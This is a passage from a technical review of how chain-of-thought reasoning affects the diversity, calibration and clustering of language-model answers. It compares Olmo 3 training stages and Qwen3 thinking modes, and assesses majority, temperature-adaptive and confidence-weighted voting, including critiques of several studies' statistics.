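The weighted vote usually saved computation. Iwase and colleagues measured how many tokens it took to reach 99% of the improvement that ordinary voting eventually achieves over a single answer. The weighted vote needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary voting, and up to 21 times fewer. The savings were greatest where the gap in recurrence was large and single answers were often wrong. On AIME 2025, where Nemotron3-30B already gets 90% right with one sample, the weighted vote needed more tokens than ordinary voting.

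In most cases, it also separated right chains from wrong ones better than scores based on token probabilities did. On the science problems with GPT-OSS-120B, its AUROC was 0.72, and no other score exceeded 0.57. So checking whether the answer changes when the end of a chain is rewritten can detect uncertainty that the probabilities within a single chain do not show.

### Calibration and uncertainty from step to step

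If commitment builds up over a chain, the gap between confidence and accuracy might widen with each step. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, reports this pattern for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 GSM8K questions, with the calibration error of token probabilities growing from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth.

This is poor evidence of growing commitment. The confidence score was calculated from the average log-probability of all the tokens in a step, rather than from the probability of the answer. The score also hardly varied. After rescaling, it lay between 0.802 and 0.818 for every question at the first step, so the calibration error is just the gap between about 0.81 and the model's accuracy, which was 63% overall.

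The set of questions also changed between steps, because all 300 chains had a first step but only 42 had an eighth. If the score stayed near 0.81, as Zhao says it roughly did, an error of 0.312 means the model answered about half of those 42 questions correctly. Questions that need eight steps are probably harder, which would produce the whole increase in error even if confidence didn't change during a chain.

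In a second, more relevant measurement from the same study, Zhao sampled five continuations after each step and calculated the entropy of their final answers. The total fall in entropy did not predict correctness, averaging 0.59 in chains that reached a correct answer and 0.68 in chains that reached a wrong one. The wrong chains therefore removed at least as much uncertainty as the correct ones, which fits commitment better than useful calculation.

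But accuracy varied with how entropy changed from step to step. When entropy never rose, 68.8% of the answers were right, compared with 50.8% when it rose once and 28.6% when it rose two or more times. Mistral-7B showed an even larger difference between chains with and without a rise. When Zhao repeated the original experiment with three random seeds, however, the average difference was only 9 percentage points, compared with 22 in the main run. A rise in entropy may mark a step that conflicts with earlier ones, in which case the content of the steps does affect how certain the model is. It may also mark a hard question, although the association remained after adjusting for chain length, question length and agreement among three sampled chains.

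### Forcing an answer before the chain is complete

The experiments described so far start from chains that are mostly or entirely complete. Stopping a model early and making it answer can show whether the answer was there from the beginning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B to answer before the first sentence of each chain and again after every sentence.

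For Qwen3-4B, they report that the answer changed on only 32% of questions, averaged over four kinds of task and ignoring brief changes. The rate varied widely between tasks. Across the models, the forced answer never changed on 50% to 68% of multiple-choice questions, 8% to 31% of mathematics problems with mostly numeric answers, and 87% to 99% of tasks that involved choosing a software tool. The chain therefore altered the answer at least once on most of the mathematics problems, which is hard to reconcile with the model having decided in advance.

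The answer format accounts for some of the contrast. With four options, a random first guess has a one in four chance of matching the final answer, while a guessed number almost never matches. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have justified a choice it had already made, or it may have checked a good first guess and found nothing wrong with it.

The same ambiguity affects the text that follows the last change of answer. On multiple-choice questions, this text made up between 35% and 47% of the chain. Datta and colleagues describe such text as explanation after the decision. They cut about 500 tokens per question in Qwen3-4B by stopping when a classifier judged that the answer had settled, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. But checks that usually confirm an answer can still be useful, because nobody knows beforehand which of them will find a mistake.

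Other truncation experiments also find that the answer is often settled before the chain ends. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) reports that the answers of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs often stopped changing early in the chain. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), keeping the first three-quarters of a chain preserved over 90% of the correct solutions, while keeping only the first half lost about a quarter of them. Shorter chains also corrected more of the wrong answers. Some of these corrections may come from avoiding later mistakes, but wrong answers can only improve, and any change to the procedure will make a few of them right.

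How the experimenter stops the chain can affect the result. *OS-Pruner* (2026) describes models that, after an early cut, kept reasoning in the part of the output reserved for the answer, though GPT-OSS-20B did not. An experiment that allows this continued reasoning will overstate how much the model had worked out before the cut. Datta and colleagues reduced the problem on multiple-choice and numeric questions by reading only the most probable option or token.

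Forecasting gives the clearest case for an answer that precedes the chain. In the study by Sarfati and colleagues, the chain seldom corrected a wrong answer. The immediate answer matched the most common answer after free reasoning on 67% of questions in the main test set, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the correct one was usually missing from the model's list of candidates. Calculation can't identify a future election winner if the evidence isn't in the prompt or the weights.

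In a related test, Sarfati and colleagues changed the evidence instead of the chain by removing single news articles from the prompts of a smaller forecasting model. In 460 cases, this moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of those the reasoning changed no more than it would between two ordinary runs. In such cases, the article seems to have influenced the forecast other than through the written steps. But the comparison relied on overlapping words and characters, so it could have missed a small but decisive change in wording.

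### Forcing the chain to continue

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, found that models became more uncertain when made to reason past the point where they would normally stop. If every additional step committed a model more firmly, this extra reasoning should have left almost no uncertainty. Whenever one of three small reasoning models tried to stop thinking, they removed the marker that ends its reasoning, inserted the word "Wait" and let it continue.

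A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. The entropy of its answers rose from 0.23 to 2.79 by the time the chains averaged 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, the entropy rose from 0.02 to 3.0.

The researchers sampled these answers after one extended chain, so the entropy describes uncertainty within a chain rather than disagreement between chains. Different wordings of the same answer also probably inflate the entropy. On MATH-500, accuracy was still 78.3% when the entropy reached 3.0. Even if the unit is bits, the wrong answers to a typical question would have to spread evenly over more than a thousand values to produce that much entropy. The fall in accuracy is firmer evidence that the extra text pulled the models away from answers they had already found.

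Ghosal and colleagues argue that the early gain in accuracy was an illusion, because more varied answers are more often right by luck. That can happen on questions where a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. But variety lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets right, and this model already answered 82% of GSM8K correctly. If the model corrected a few mistakes on a second look, that would explain the early gain at least as well.

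The result contrasts with the experiment by Welch and colleagues, in which a model reasoned and answered over several rounds and became nearly certain after the first. Both procedures add text after a conclusion, but Welch and colleagues kept the completed answer in view and asked for another, while the procedure here repeatedly inserts a word that usually introduces a doubt. The models and tasks also differ, but the contrast suggests that the content of the added text matters more than its amount. A chain can therefore undo a model's commitment to an answer, though in this case that did more harm than good.

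### Both processes in the same model

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, varied the difficulty of the questions and found both early commitment and gradual calculation in the same models. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and on the harder GPQA-Diamond. At many points in each chain, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways: by forcing an early answer, by applying a probe (a small classifier trained to read the answer from the model's internal activations), and by having another language model judge whether the text so far indicated an answer.

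On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, well before the text revealed the answer. In 215 of 522 chains by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% from the first step to the last. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together, as expected if the model was working out the answer in writing. The difference between the two benchmarks was sharp for DeepSeek-R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS, whose internal state still indicated the answer somewhat earlier than its text did on the harder questions.

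Two of DeepSeek-R1's chains show the difference. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, but the probe had predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence from the beginning. Another question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence grew to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38 the chain mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to a new answer.

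Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. In smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the probe predicted the final answer less accurately at the start of an MMLU chain, and in the 1.5-billion-parameter version its accuracy began near chance. A small model may need to reason through a question that a large model can answer from memory. Phrases expressing reconsideration or sudden realization appeared about half as often per step in chains where the probe's confidence was high throughout, so they seem to reflect some real uncertainty.

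A probe can only show that information about the answer is present, and forcing an answer puts the model in a situation that may have been rare in training. Still, the two methods agree closely enough on MMLU to make early commitment the more likely explanation there. On GPQA-Diamond, the low starting accuracy makes it unlikely that the chains merely explain an answer the model had already chosen.

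A model may also do both within one chain, calculating until it states a result that then makes the final answer nearly certain. This would explain why the forced answer kept changing in some mathematics problems even though probabilities are high at the end of chains, and why they are high even after mistakes.

When a model commits to an answer affects how much its chains agree. If it samples an answer before it starts reasoning and the chain only justifies that answer, the sampled answers will be as varied as direct ones. They become less varied only if the reasoning shifts probability from some answers to others. This can happen because the calculation favors one answer, or because chains tend to end on the answer that was already most probable, whether or not it is correct.

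## Comparisons of training stages: how much narrowing is learned

A reasoning model's answers may be alike because of the chain of thought it writes or because of its earlier training. In Olmo 3, a family of open models, training removed most of the variety in what the replies meant, and deleting the chain restored little of it except in summaries. On mathematics problems, however, the final answers varied more without the chain.

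### From base model to reasoning model

Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and usually train it further in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example responses. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses and receives a reward for good ones, such as correct solutions. Most developers release only the finished model, but the Olmo 3 team published the weights after every stage.

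Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 of these copies, each with about seven billion parameters, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* The copies come from three lines of training:

- Think models learned from about 2.3 million chains written by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then went through preference tuning and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model. They had a second round of fine-tuning on examples from more sources, with the reasoning removed, and then the same two later stages.
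- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Each model wrote 16 replies per prompt at a temperature of 0.6, on 15 tasks ranging from mathematics and code to summaries, stories and contested questions. The researchers deleted the Think models' chains of thought before measuring anything, so the results cover only the text that follows them.

Their main measure uses a separate network that turns each reply into a vector $e_i$, placing texts with similar meanings close together. For $K$ replies, the diversity score is the average distance between pairs:

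$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

A score of 0 means the network can't distinguish between the replies. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score.

| | Fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

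Both full lines ended with about a third of the original diversity but lost it at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early loss in the Think line to its narrow data, all written by two related models. In the Instruct line, the second round of fine-tuning raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%, which supports this explanation. The lines also differ in other ways, so the study can't isolate the number of sources as the cause.

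The RL-Zero models are weak evidence that a model can become much more accurate without narrowing. They seem to avoid the loss, but they also learned less. Their first answers on GSM8K were right 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model.

Results on the other three measures were more mixed. The estimated number of distinct meanings among the 16 replies fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The number of distinct word sequences rose on many tasks. The final Think model used far more varied wording in its stories than the base model, although the stories were more alike. The last measure, which uses a model to classify whether replies imply or contradict one another, fell on most tasks but by varying amounts.

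Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes, so the researchers repeated the measurement on correct replies alone. On GSM8K, the diversity score still fell, from 0.135 in the base model to 0.050 in the final Think model. Correct replies to a mathematics problem all end in the same answer, so this loss is in the wording and method of the solutions and does not change how many votes the right answer gets.

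### Deleting the chain from a reasoning model

To find out whether the chain itself causes the narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section into the Think models' output, so that the models went straight to the reply. They report that diversity did not recover, apart from a slight increase in story writing and a smaller one in instruction following. Their detailed results show larger exceptions in summarization. These are the diversity scores for the final Think model:

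| | Base model | Think, with chain | Think, without chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.411 | 0.117 | 0.060 |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 |
| TL;DR summaries | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| XSum summaries | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| Average of all 15 tasks | 0.323 | 0.117 | 0.142 |

Deleting the chain recovered more than four-fifths of the lost diversity on TL;DR, which uses Reddit posts, and about two-thirds on CNN/DailyMail. Across the 12 non-summarization tasks, the average was 0.118 with and without the chain.

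The summaries also got much worse without the chain. A judge model preferred the Think model's CNN/DailyMail summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with the chain and 50% without it. On TL;DR, the figure dropped from 38% to 13%. Some of the recovered variety may come from failed summaries rather than a wider range of good ones.

For most tasks, asking a trained reasoning model to answer without a chain of thought is therefore unlikely to restore the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss is in the weights and that users can't undo it this way. That is a reasonable reading of the results for open-ended text, but the results are only indirect evidence about chain-of-thought prompts, since the Think models had learned to write chains.

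The experiment also put the Think models in an unfamiliar situation, as the researchers acknowledge. They had learned to answer after a long chain, and an empty one may have disrupted them in ways that hide a change in diversity. The Instruct models partly address this concern, since they learned to reply without a separate chain and ended up about as narrow. But they were trained from a Think model, so they may have inherited some of its narrowness.

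The model also probably did not stop reasoning. Without the chain, it still answered 75% of GSM8K questions correctly, which is high for a model of this size if it writes no steps. It probably wrote some steps in its reply, as the models tested by Ariel and colleagues often did. If so, the experiment compares replies that follow a long chain with replies that contain a short one.

### Comparison with the Qwen3 switch

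Althoubi found that turning off Qwen3's thinking mode made wrong answers less alike. That seems to conflict with these results, but Althoubi checked whether wrong final answers matched, while the diversity score compares whole replies. By that score, two solutions with the same wording that end in 18 and 26 are closer together than two differently worded solutions that both end in 18, even though only the second pair count as votes for the same answer.

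The Olmo study also reports how often the first answer was right and how often at least one of the 16 was. These figures roughly indicate whether the final answers varied.

| | With chain, first answer right | With chain, any of 16 right | Without chain, first answer right | Without chain, any of 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93% | 94–97% | 75% | 94% |
| MATH, algebra | 77% | 79% | 49% | 68% |
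| MATH, geometry | 51% | 60% | 20% | 39% |

The gap between the two figures is roughly the share of questions on which the model's first answer was wrong but another sample was right. On algebra, this gap was 2 percentage points with the chain and 20 without it, and on geometry it was 9 with the chain and 19 without it. So deleting the chain made the final answers more varied on these problems, although the diversity score barely changed on algebra and fell on geometry.

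Lower accuracy could explain much of this variation, but probably not all of it on algebra. With the chain, the model missed 23% of the questions at first, and another sample corrected about one in eleven of those misses, compared with more than one in three without the chain. But the questions missed with the chain are presumably harder, which would also make them less likely to be corrected.

The measure based on contradictions also rose when the chain was removed, from 0.70 to 0.87 on GSM8K and from 0.73 to 0.91 on algebra. Karouzos and colleagues take this as a sign of diverse wrong answers, which would fit the Qwen3 result. But a mix of right answers and one repeated wrong answer would also contain more contradictions. Calculating the error collision rate from the same samples would distinguish between these explanations.

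The two studies' results agree in direction where they can be compared. Qwen3 is the better test of how a chain of thought affects final answers, because its developers trained it to answer both with and without one. The Olmo experiment follows one model through each training stage, so it is more informative about the effects of training.

### Stories with and without thinking

With stories, as with opinion questions, accuracy can't explain a change in variety. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) had each model write two stories for each of 44 writing prompts from Reddit. A judge then read a reference story and two candidates, and chose the candidate whose narrative was more similar to the reference. A model's self-similarity is how often the judge chose that model's second story when the reference was also by that model. In a comparison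 of ten models and human writers, most of the larger models scored between 80% and 90%, while the human writers scored 31%.

Qwen3-30B's self-similarity was 89.8% with thinking on and 83.5% with it off. Deleting the chain also made Olmo's stories slightly more varied. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that chains impose a template on the plot, but they didn't test this.

The result for OLMo 3.1 is unclear. Thennal D K and Hatzel write that the thinking model had lower self-similarity, "at 93.5 vs 89.8". If the thinking model comes first, as it does in their sentence about Qwen3, its self-similarity was actually higher. The 89.8 is also identical to the Qwen3 figure, so one of the numbers may be a copying error. The comparison also couldn't isolate the effect of the chain of thought, because Think and Instruct were trained separately.

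The paper concludes that reasoning has at most a mild effect that depends on the model family. Given the doubt about OLMo, the evidence for a difference between families is weaker than the evidence that the effect is small. The comparison also used a small model as the judge, which agreed with human annotators 77% of the time.

Training made a clearer difference. Plots from the fine-tuned version of the 7B Olmo Instruct model were less self-similar than plots from the two later versions, one taken after preference tuning and the other after reinforcement learning. Making sampling more random by raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced the fine-tuned version's self-similarity from 99% to 77% but hardly affected the later two.

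### Instruction tuning and direct answers

Training can also concentrate a model's answers when the model writes no chain of thought. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three multiple-choice benchmarks. They calculated the entropy of each model's probabilities for the answer options, scaled so that 1 means all options are equally likely. The instruction-tuned version had lower entropy in all nine comparisons.

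The results on MMLU are the most useful because accuracy barely changed for two of the models:

| | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Entropy, base | Entropy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8% | 71.7% | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6% | 59.7% | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1% | 68.4% | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

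After tuning, Qwen and Mistral became much more certain without becoming more accurate. Calibration error rose in all nine comparisons, though in some by less than 0.02. If a study compares a tuned model using chain-of-thought prompting with a base model answering directly, part of the difference could therefore come from the tuning rather than the prompting.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same model both prompts. Their results also don't suggest that tuning had already concentrated the direct answers. Without the chain-of-thought prompt, the first-second distance was about the same for the two tuned models as for the base model. However, the models came from different families, and the questions were probably mathematical, so both tuned and base models may have had to guess when answering directly.

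Proskurina and colleagues also sampled five explanations for each question and measured how much their wording overlapped. Overlap rose after tuning in all nine comparisons. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it still rose when they matched the explanations for length and kept only questions that the model answered the same way before and after tuning. The share of distinct word pairs also rose for Mistral and Llama, and hardly changed for Qwen. So tuned models can use a wider vocabulary even when their explanations are more alike. Because the models wrote these explanations for an answer already chosen, the experiment can't show whether freely written chains would have led to different answers.

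### Variety among the steps of a chain

*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures a model's branching factor, the effective number of choices it has at each token. Alignment tuning, the training that makes a model helpful and safe, typically reduced this number by a factor of two to five. The number also falls as a text goes on, so the paper argues that a chain of thought makes answers more stable by placing them later in the text, where the model has fewer choices.

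This explains why an answer is predictable after one particular chain, but not why different chains should lead to the same answer. Even with an effective 1.2 choices per token, a 100-token chain has about 80 million equally likely versions. Whether those versions lead to different answers depends on whether they differ in reasoning or only in wording.

Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, compared models that had learned from a stronger model's chains of thought with the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They took 200 partly finished solutions to AIME problems, sampled 128 continuations of each from both versions, and used another model to group the continuations by mathematical meaning.

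After reinforcement learning, the largest group's share of the continuations grew by 3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 7 for Gemma-3-12B, and the number of groups fell by about 2 and 8, respectively. In a separate test with fixed pairs of continuations, the models' preferences became stronger in more than 95% of cases, but only slightly. The average entropy of the choice fell by 0.006 to 0.035, on a scale where an even choice between two options has an entropy of 0.69. For three of the four models tested, entropy fell more when the two continuations differed in meaning than when they differed only in wording.

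This narrowing can accompany better performance, as Saha and colleagues found in a maze experiment. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on example solutions solved 7.6% of 500 mazes, and reinforcement learning raised this to 13.0%. But when the researchers prevented both versions from moving into walls, the earlier version solved 62.6% and the later one only 39.2%. Reinforcement learning had reduced illegal moves, but it had also made the model less likely to try some valid routes.

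The narrower models could still abandon their first idea. When Qwen3-8B reached a dead end, the probability that it turned back rose from less than 1% to 15%. On mathematics problems, models were also better at reaching the right answer after the researchers inserted an irrelevant step into the solution.

These findings describe how the model works through a problem and may not apply to its final answers. The partly finished solutions came only from chains that had reached the right answer, and different continuations can lead to that answer. If a model drops one of two valid methods, its chains become more alike but the vote stays the same. The vote changes only if the model becomes more or less likely to reach a particular answer, and Saha and colleagues did not measure that likelihood in this experiment.

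## Tests of majority voting on concentrated answers

Reasoning makes some models' wrong answers more alike, but there is little evidence so far that this makes majority voting less effective. Reasoning models gain fewer percentage points from voting mainly because they have fewer mistakes to correct. Concentrated errors do hurt voting on questions where the most common answer is wrong. On those questions, more samples make the result worse, and weighting the votes by confidence helps only slightly.

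### Gains from voting with and without reasoning

Althoubi compared the accuracy of a single answer with that of a majority vote among eight answers. On MATH-500, voting raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points for four models that used reasoning and 3.5 points for four that did not. Both groups included Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with thinking mode on in the first group and off in the second.

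Voting therefore seems to help reasoning models a third as much. But these models already got about 95% of the questions right with one answer, so they could gain only about five points at most. Althoubi corrected for this by dividing each gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}_8 - \text{accuracy}_1}{1 - \text{accuracy}_1}$$

The two groups are almost identical on this measure, at 0.250 with reasoning and 0.249 without. For example, voting reduced the number of the 500 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong from 26 with one answer to 18 when thinking was on, and from 78 to 53 when it was off.

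The match is closer than the data support. Individual models range from 0.17 to 0.32, and the lowest figure comes from a gain of only three questions. On the other four benchmarks, the reasoning models captured more of the possible gain than the other models did (0.163 against 0.091). The measure also includes questions that a model never gets right, which voting cannot correct.

Althoubi attributes the result to two effects that roughly cancel. When most samples for a question are wrong, more concentrated errors make the correct answer less likely to win the vote, but reasoning also makes such questions rarer. In the Qwen3 models, the share of questions with fewer than half the samples right averaged 36.9% with thinking off and 13.6% with it on. The drop was largest in mathematics. For Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 79.8% to 17.0% on AIME but only from 47.0% to 33.9% on GPQA-Diamond.

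Concentration should matter most on questions where most samples are still wrong. If three of eight samples are right, the right answer wins the vote when the five wrong answers all differ but loses when four of them match. Among questions with at least one right sample but fewer than half right, voting returned the right answer 9.8% of the time with reasoning and 14.4% without. Both Qwen3 pairs showed a difference in the same direction. But each reasoning model had only 47 to 107 such questions, and a gap this consistent across models would arise by chance about one time in ten.

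The mix of questions could also account for some of the gap. The shares reported for each benchmark imply that multiple-choice questions made up about half of the questions Qwen3-8B mostly got wrong with thinking off, and about three-quarters with thinking on. Wrong answers match more often on multiple-choice questions in either mode, so voting would correct fewer errors with thinking on even if thinking itself had no effect on how errors cluster. Comparing the modes within each benchmark avoids this problem, but only four comparisons had enough questions. In three of them, voting corrected fewer errors with thinking on.

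### How voting can hurt most questions and still raise the average

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. A majority vote over the 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Voting still raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

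Both results follow from the voting theorem. As the number of samples grows, the vote almost always returns the model's most common answer, so its accuracy on each question approaches either 100% or 0%. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 60 of them, a wrong answer is the most common and the right one has a probability of 25%. On the other 40, the right answer is the most common, with a probability of 55%. A single sample is then right 37% of the time on average. A vote over a very large number of samples gets the 40 right and the 60 wrong, for an accuracy of 40%. Voting therefore lowers accuracy on 60% of the questions but raises the average by three points.

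In general, a majority vote over many samples beats a single sample on average if the share of questions where the right answer is the most common one exceeds the average accuracy of one sample. That share can easily be under half when the model is right only a third of the time.

The gains on individual questions can also be larger than the losses. A right answer that isn't the most likely answer has a probability of at most 50%, so voting can't lower accuracy by more than 50 points on any question. The largest loss was 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, while the largest gain was 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

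The share of questions that voting hurts therefore mostly measures how often a wrong answer is the most common one. Someone who can't tell which questions those are still does slightly better by voting. The study also can't show whether chains of thought make wrong answers the most common, because it doesn't include a comparison with direct answering.

### Changing the temperature between samples

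Li and colleagues proposed a way to control how concentrated the answers are during sampling. They had found that with enough samples, voting was usually most accurate at a temperature near 1, even though single answers were less accurate there. With fewer samples, lower temperatures worked better. Raising the temperature spreads out the votes, so it takes more samples to identify the leading answer. Fewer samples are enough at a low temperature, but the leading answer may be a wrong one that the model often gives.

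Their method divides a fixed budget of samples into three phases:

1. Draw five answers at a starting temperature and calculate the first-second distance. If it is more than 0.05 above a threshold, raise the temperature by 0.1. If it is more than 0.05 below, lower the temperature by 0.1. Otherwise, leave it unchanged.
2. Draw more answers until half the budget is gone, then adjust the temperature again by the same rule.
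3. Draw the remaining answers and take a majority vote over all of them.

The temperature can therefore change by at most 0.2 from its starting value. With a budget of ten, the second phase is empty, because the first five answers already use half the budget.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models on GSM8K and MATH, with starting temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. With 40 samples, the method raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MATH, compared with keeping the temperature fixed. With ten samples, the gains were about half as large. At the best starting temperature for each model, the average gain with 40 samples was only 0.3 points on GSM8K and 0.2 on MATH. The method is therefore most useful to someone who doesn't know which temperature works best for the model.

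If chain-of-thought prompting widens the first-second distance, this rule will tend to raise the temperature and restore some variety. The rule uses only the distance, so this happens whether the leading answer is right or wrong.

The threshold comes from a statistical test of whether the leader in the sample is truly ahead of the runner-up. Li and colleagues require a lead of 1.64 standard errors, which should limit mistakes to about 5%. For $N$ samples in which the top two answers have shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, they calculate the standard error as

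$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{N}}$$

This is at most $1/\sqrt{2N}$, which gives a threshold of $1.16/\sqrt{N}$. But the formula treats the two shares as independent. In fact, a vote for one answer can't also go to the other, so when one share is unusually high, the other tends to be low. The difference between them therefore varies more than the formula allows, and its true variance is

$$\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2) + 2p_1p_2}{N}$$

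If there are only two answers and they are tied, this variance equals $1/N$, twice the value Li and colleagues used. The correct threshold is then $1.64/\sqrt{N}$, which for 20 samples is 0.37 instead of 0.26. With the lower threshold, an answer that isn't truly ahead can pass the test about 12% of the time.

The error matters less when the votes are more spread out. If the top two answers are tied with a combined share of $s$, the correct threshold is $1.64\sqrt{s/N}$, which equals the published one when $s$ is one half. The published threshold is too low when two answers take most of the votes, which is more likely after answers have narrowed. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping group, includes the missing term. The measured gains are still valid, but they come from a rule that raises the temperature more readily than its statistical justification allows.

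### Weighting votes by confidence

Another approach gives some chains more weight than others. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the possible benefit with a two-answer question that the model gets right 60% of the time. A plain vote needs about 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. If right answers counted twice as much as wrong ones, fewer than ten would be enough.

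The method gives each chain a confidence score $c_i$ and weights its vote in proportion to $e^{c_i/T}$. All votes count equally when $T$ is very large, and only the most confident chain counts when $T$ is close to zero. The best confidence scores came from asking the model whether its completed answer was correct and taking the probability of the token 1, which stood for "yes".

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models on about 17,000 questions from four benchmarks. The weighted vote with ten samples was as accurate as a plain vote with 18.6 samples, so it needed 46% fewer. With five samples, it needed 41% fewer than a plain vote of the same accuracy. When both methods used the same number of samples, weighting raised accuracy by only 1.6% with five samples and 1.1% with ten. These increases are relative, so a 1.1% gain on an accuracy of 70% is about 0.8 percentage points.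 A plain vote improves slowly after the first few samples, so it can need many more to match even a small gain in accuracy.

Althoubi found that confidence signals gave no reliable benefit over a plain majority vote of eight answers. The study tested six signals and a learned combination of them in eight models on five benchmarks, for a total of 280 comparisons. None showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only five had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

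The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases. When they disagreed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in all the other disagreements, weighting raised overall accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. A benchmark of 83 to 500 questions is too small to detect such a gain, so these results are stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

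Several differences could explain why Taubenfeld and colleagues found a clearer effect. They used many more questions and averaged over 500 resampled sets of answers, which made small gains easier to detect. They also tuned $T$ for each model and type of score, and without this tuning the saving with ten samples fell from 46% to 32%. They tested no reasoning models, while half of Althoubi's model settings used reasoning. On MATH-500, those reasoning models had little room to improve.

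A confidence score helps a vote only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong answers to the same question. A score can distinguish easy questions from hard ones without doing this. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. The right answer had the higher score in 62% of pairs when the model judged its completed answer, and in 59% when the score was the average probability of the whole text, compared with 50% expected by chance.

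The probability of the answer token seems to be less useful. In Bahuguna's data for Qwen2.5-7B, answers that differed from the majority were typically ahead of the next option by odds of about 780 million to one. Right answers had large margins somewhat more often than wrong ones across questions, but there was no detectable difference among answers to the same question. This fits the earlier finding that a chain makes its conclusion very probable, whether or not the conclusion is correct.

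In Althoubi's learned combination of signals, a higher answer probability counted against an answer in all four reasoning models. For Qwen3-8B, it counted in the answer's favor with thinking off and against it with thinking on. These weights account for the other five signals, so they don't show that a higher answer probability, taken alone, predicts a wrong answer.

Weighted voting can overturn a shared error only if chains that reach the right answer receive enough extra weight. With the misleading chains from the theory section, the wrong answer 26 has a probability of 0.689 and the right answer 0.253, so chains that reach the right answer would need about 2.7 times as much weight on average as chains that reach 26. Within-chain confidence can't provide that extra weight, because it is 0.98 for every conclusion.

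### Discarding the least confident chains

In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested methods that remove chains before the vote, which Althoubi did not. They used reasoning models on mathematics competitions and GPQA, and measured how concentrated the model's token probabilities were throughout a chain or in parts of it, rather than only in the answer.

They first drew 512 chains per question and weighted each chain's vote by its average confidence. In 14 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of a plain vote. Keeping only the most confident tenth of the chains had a much larger effect. The table shows some of the results when they measured confidence over the last 2,048 tokens.

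| | Plain vote of 512 | Most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 88.9% |

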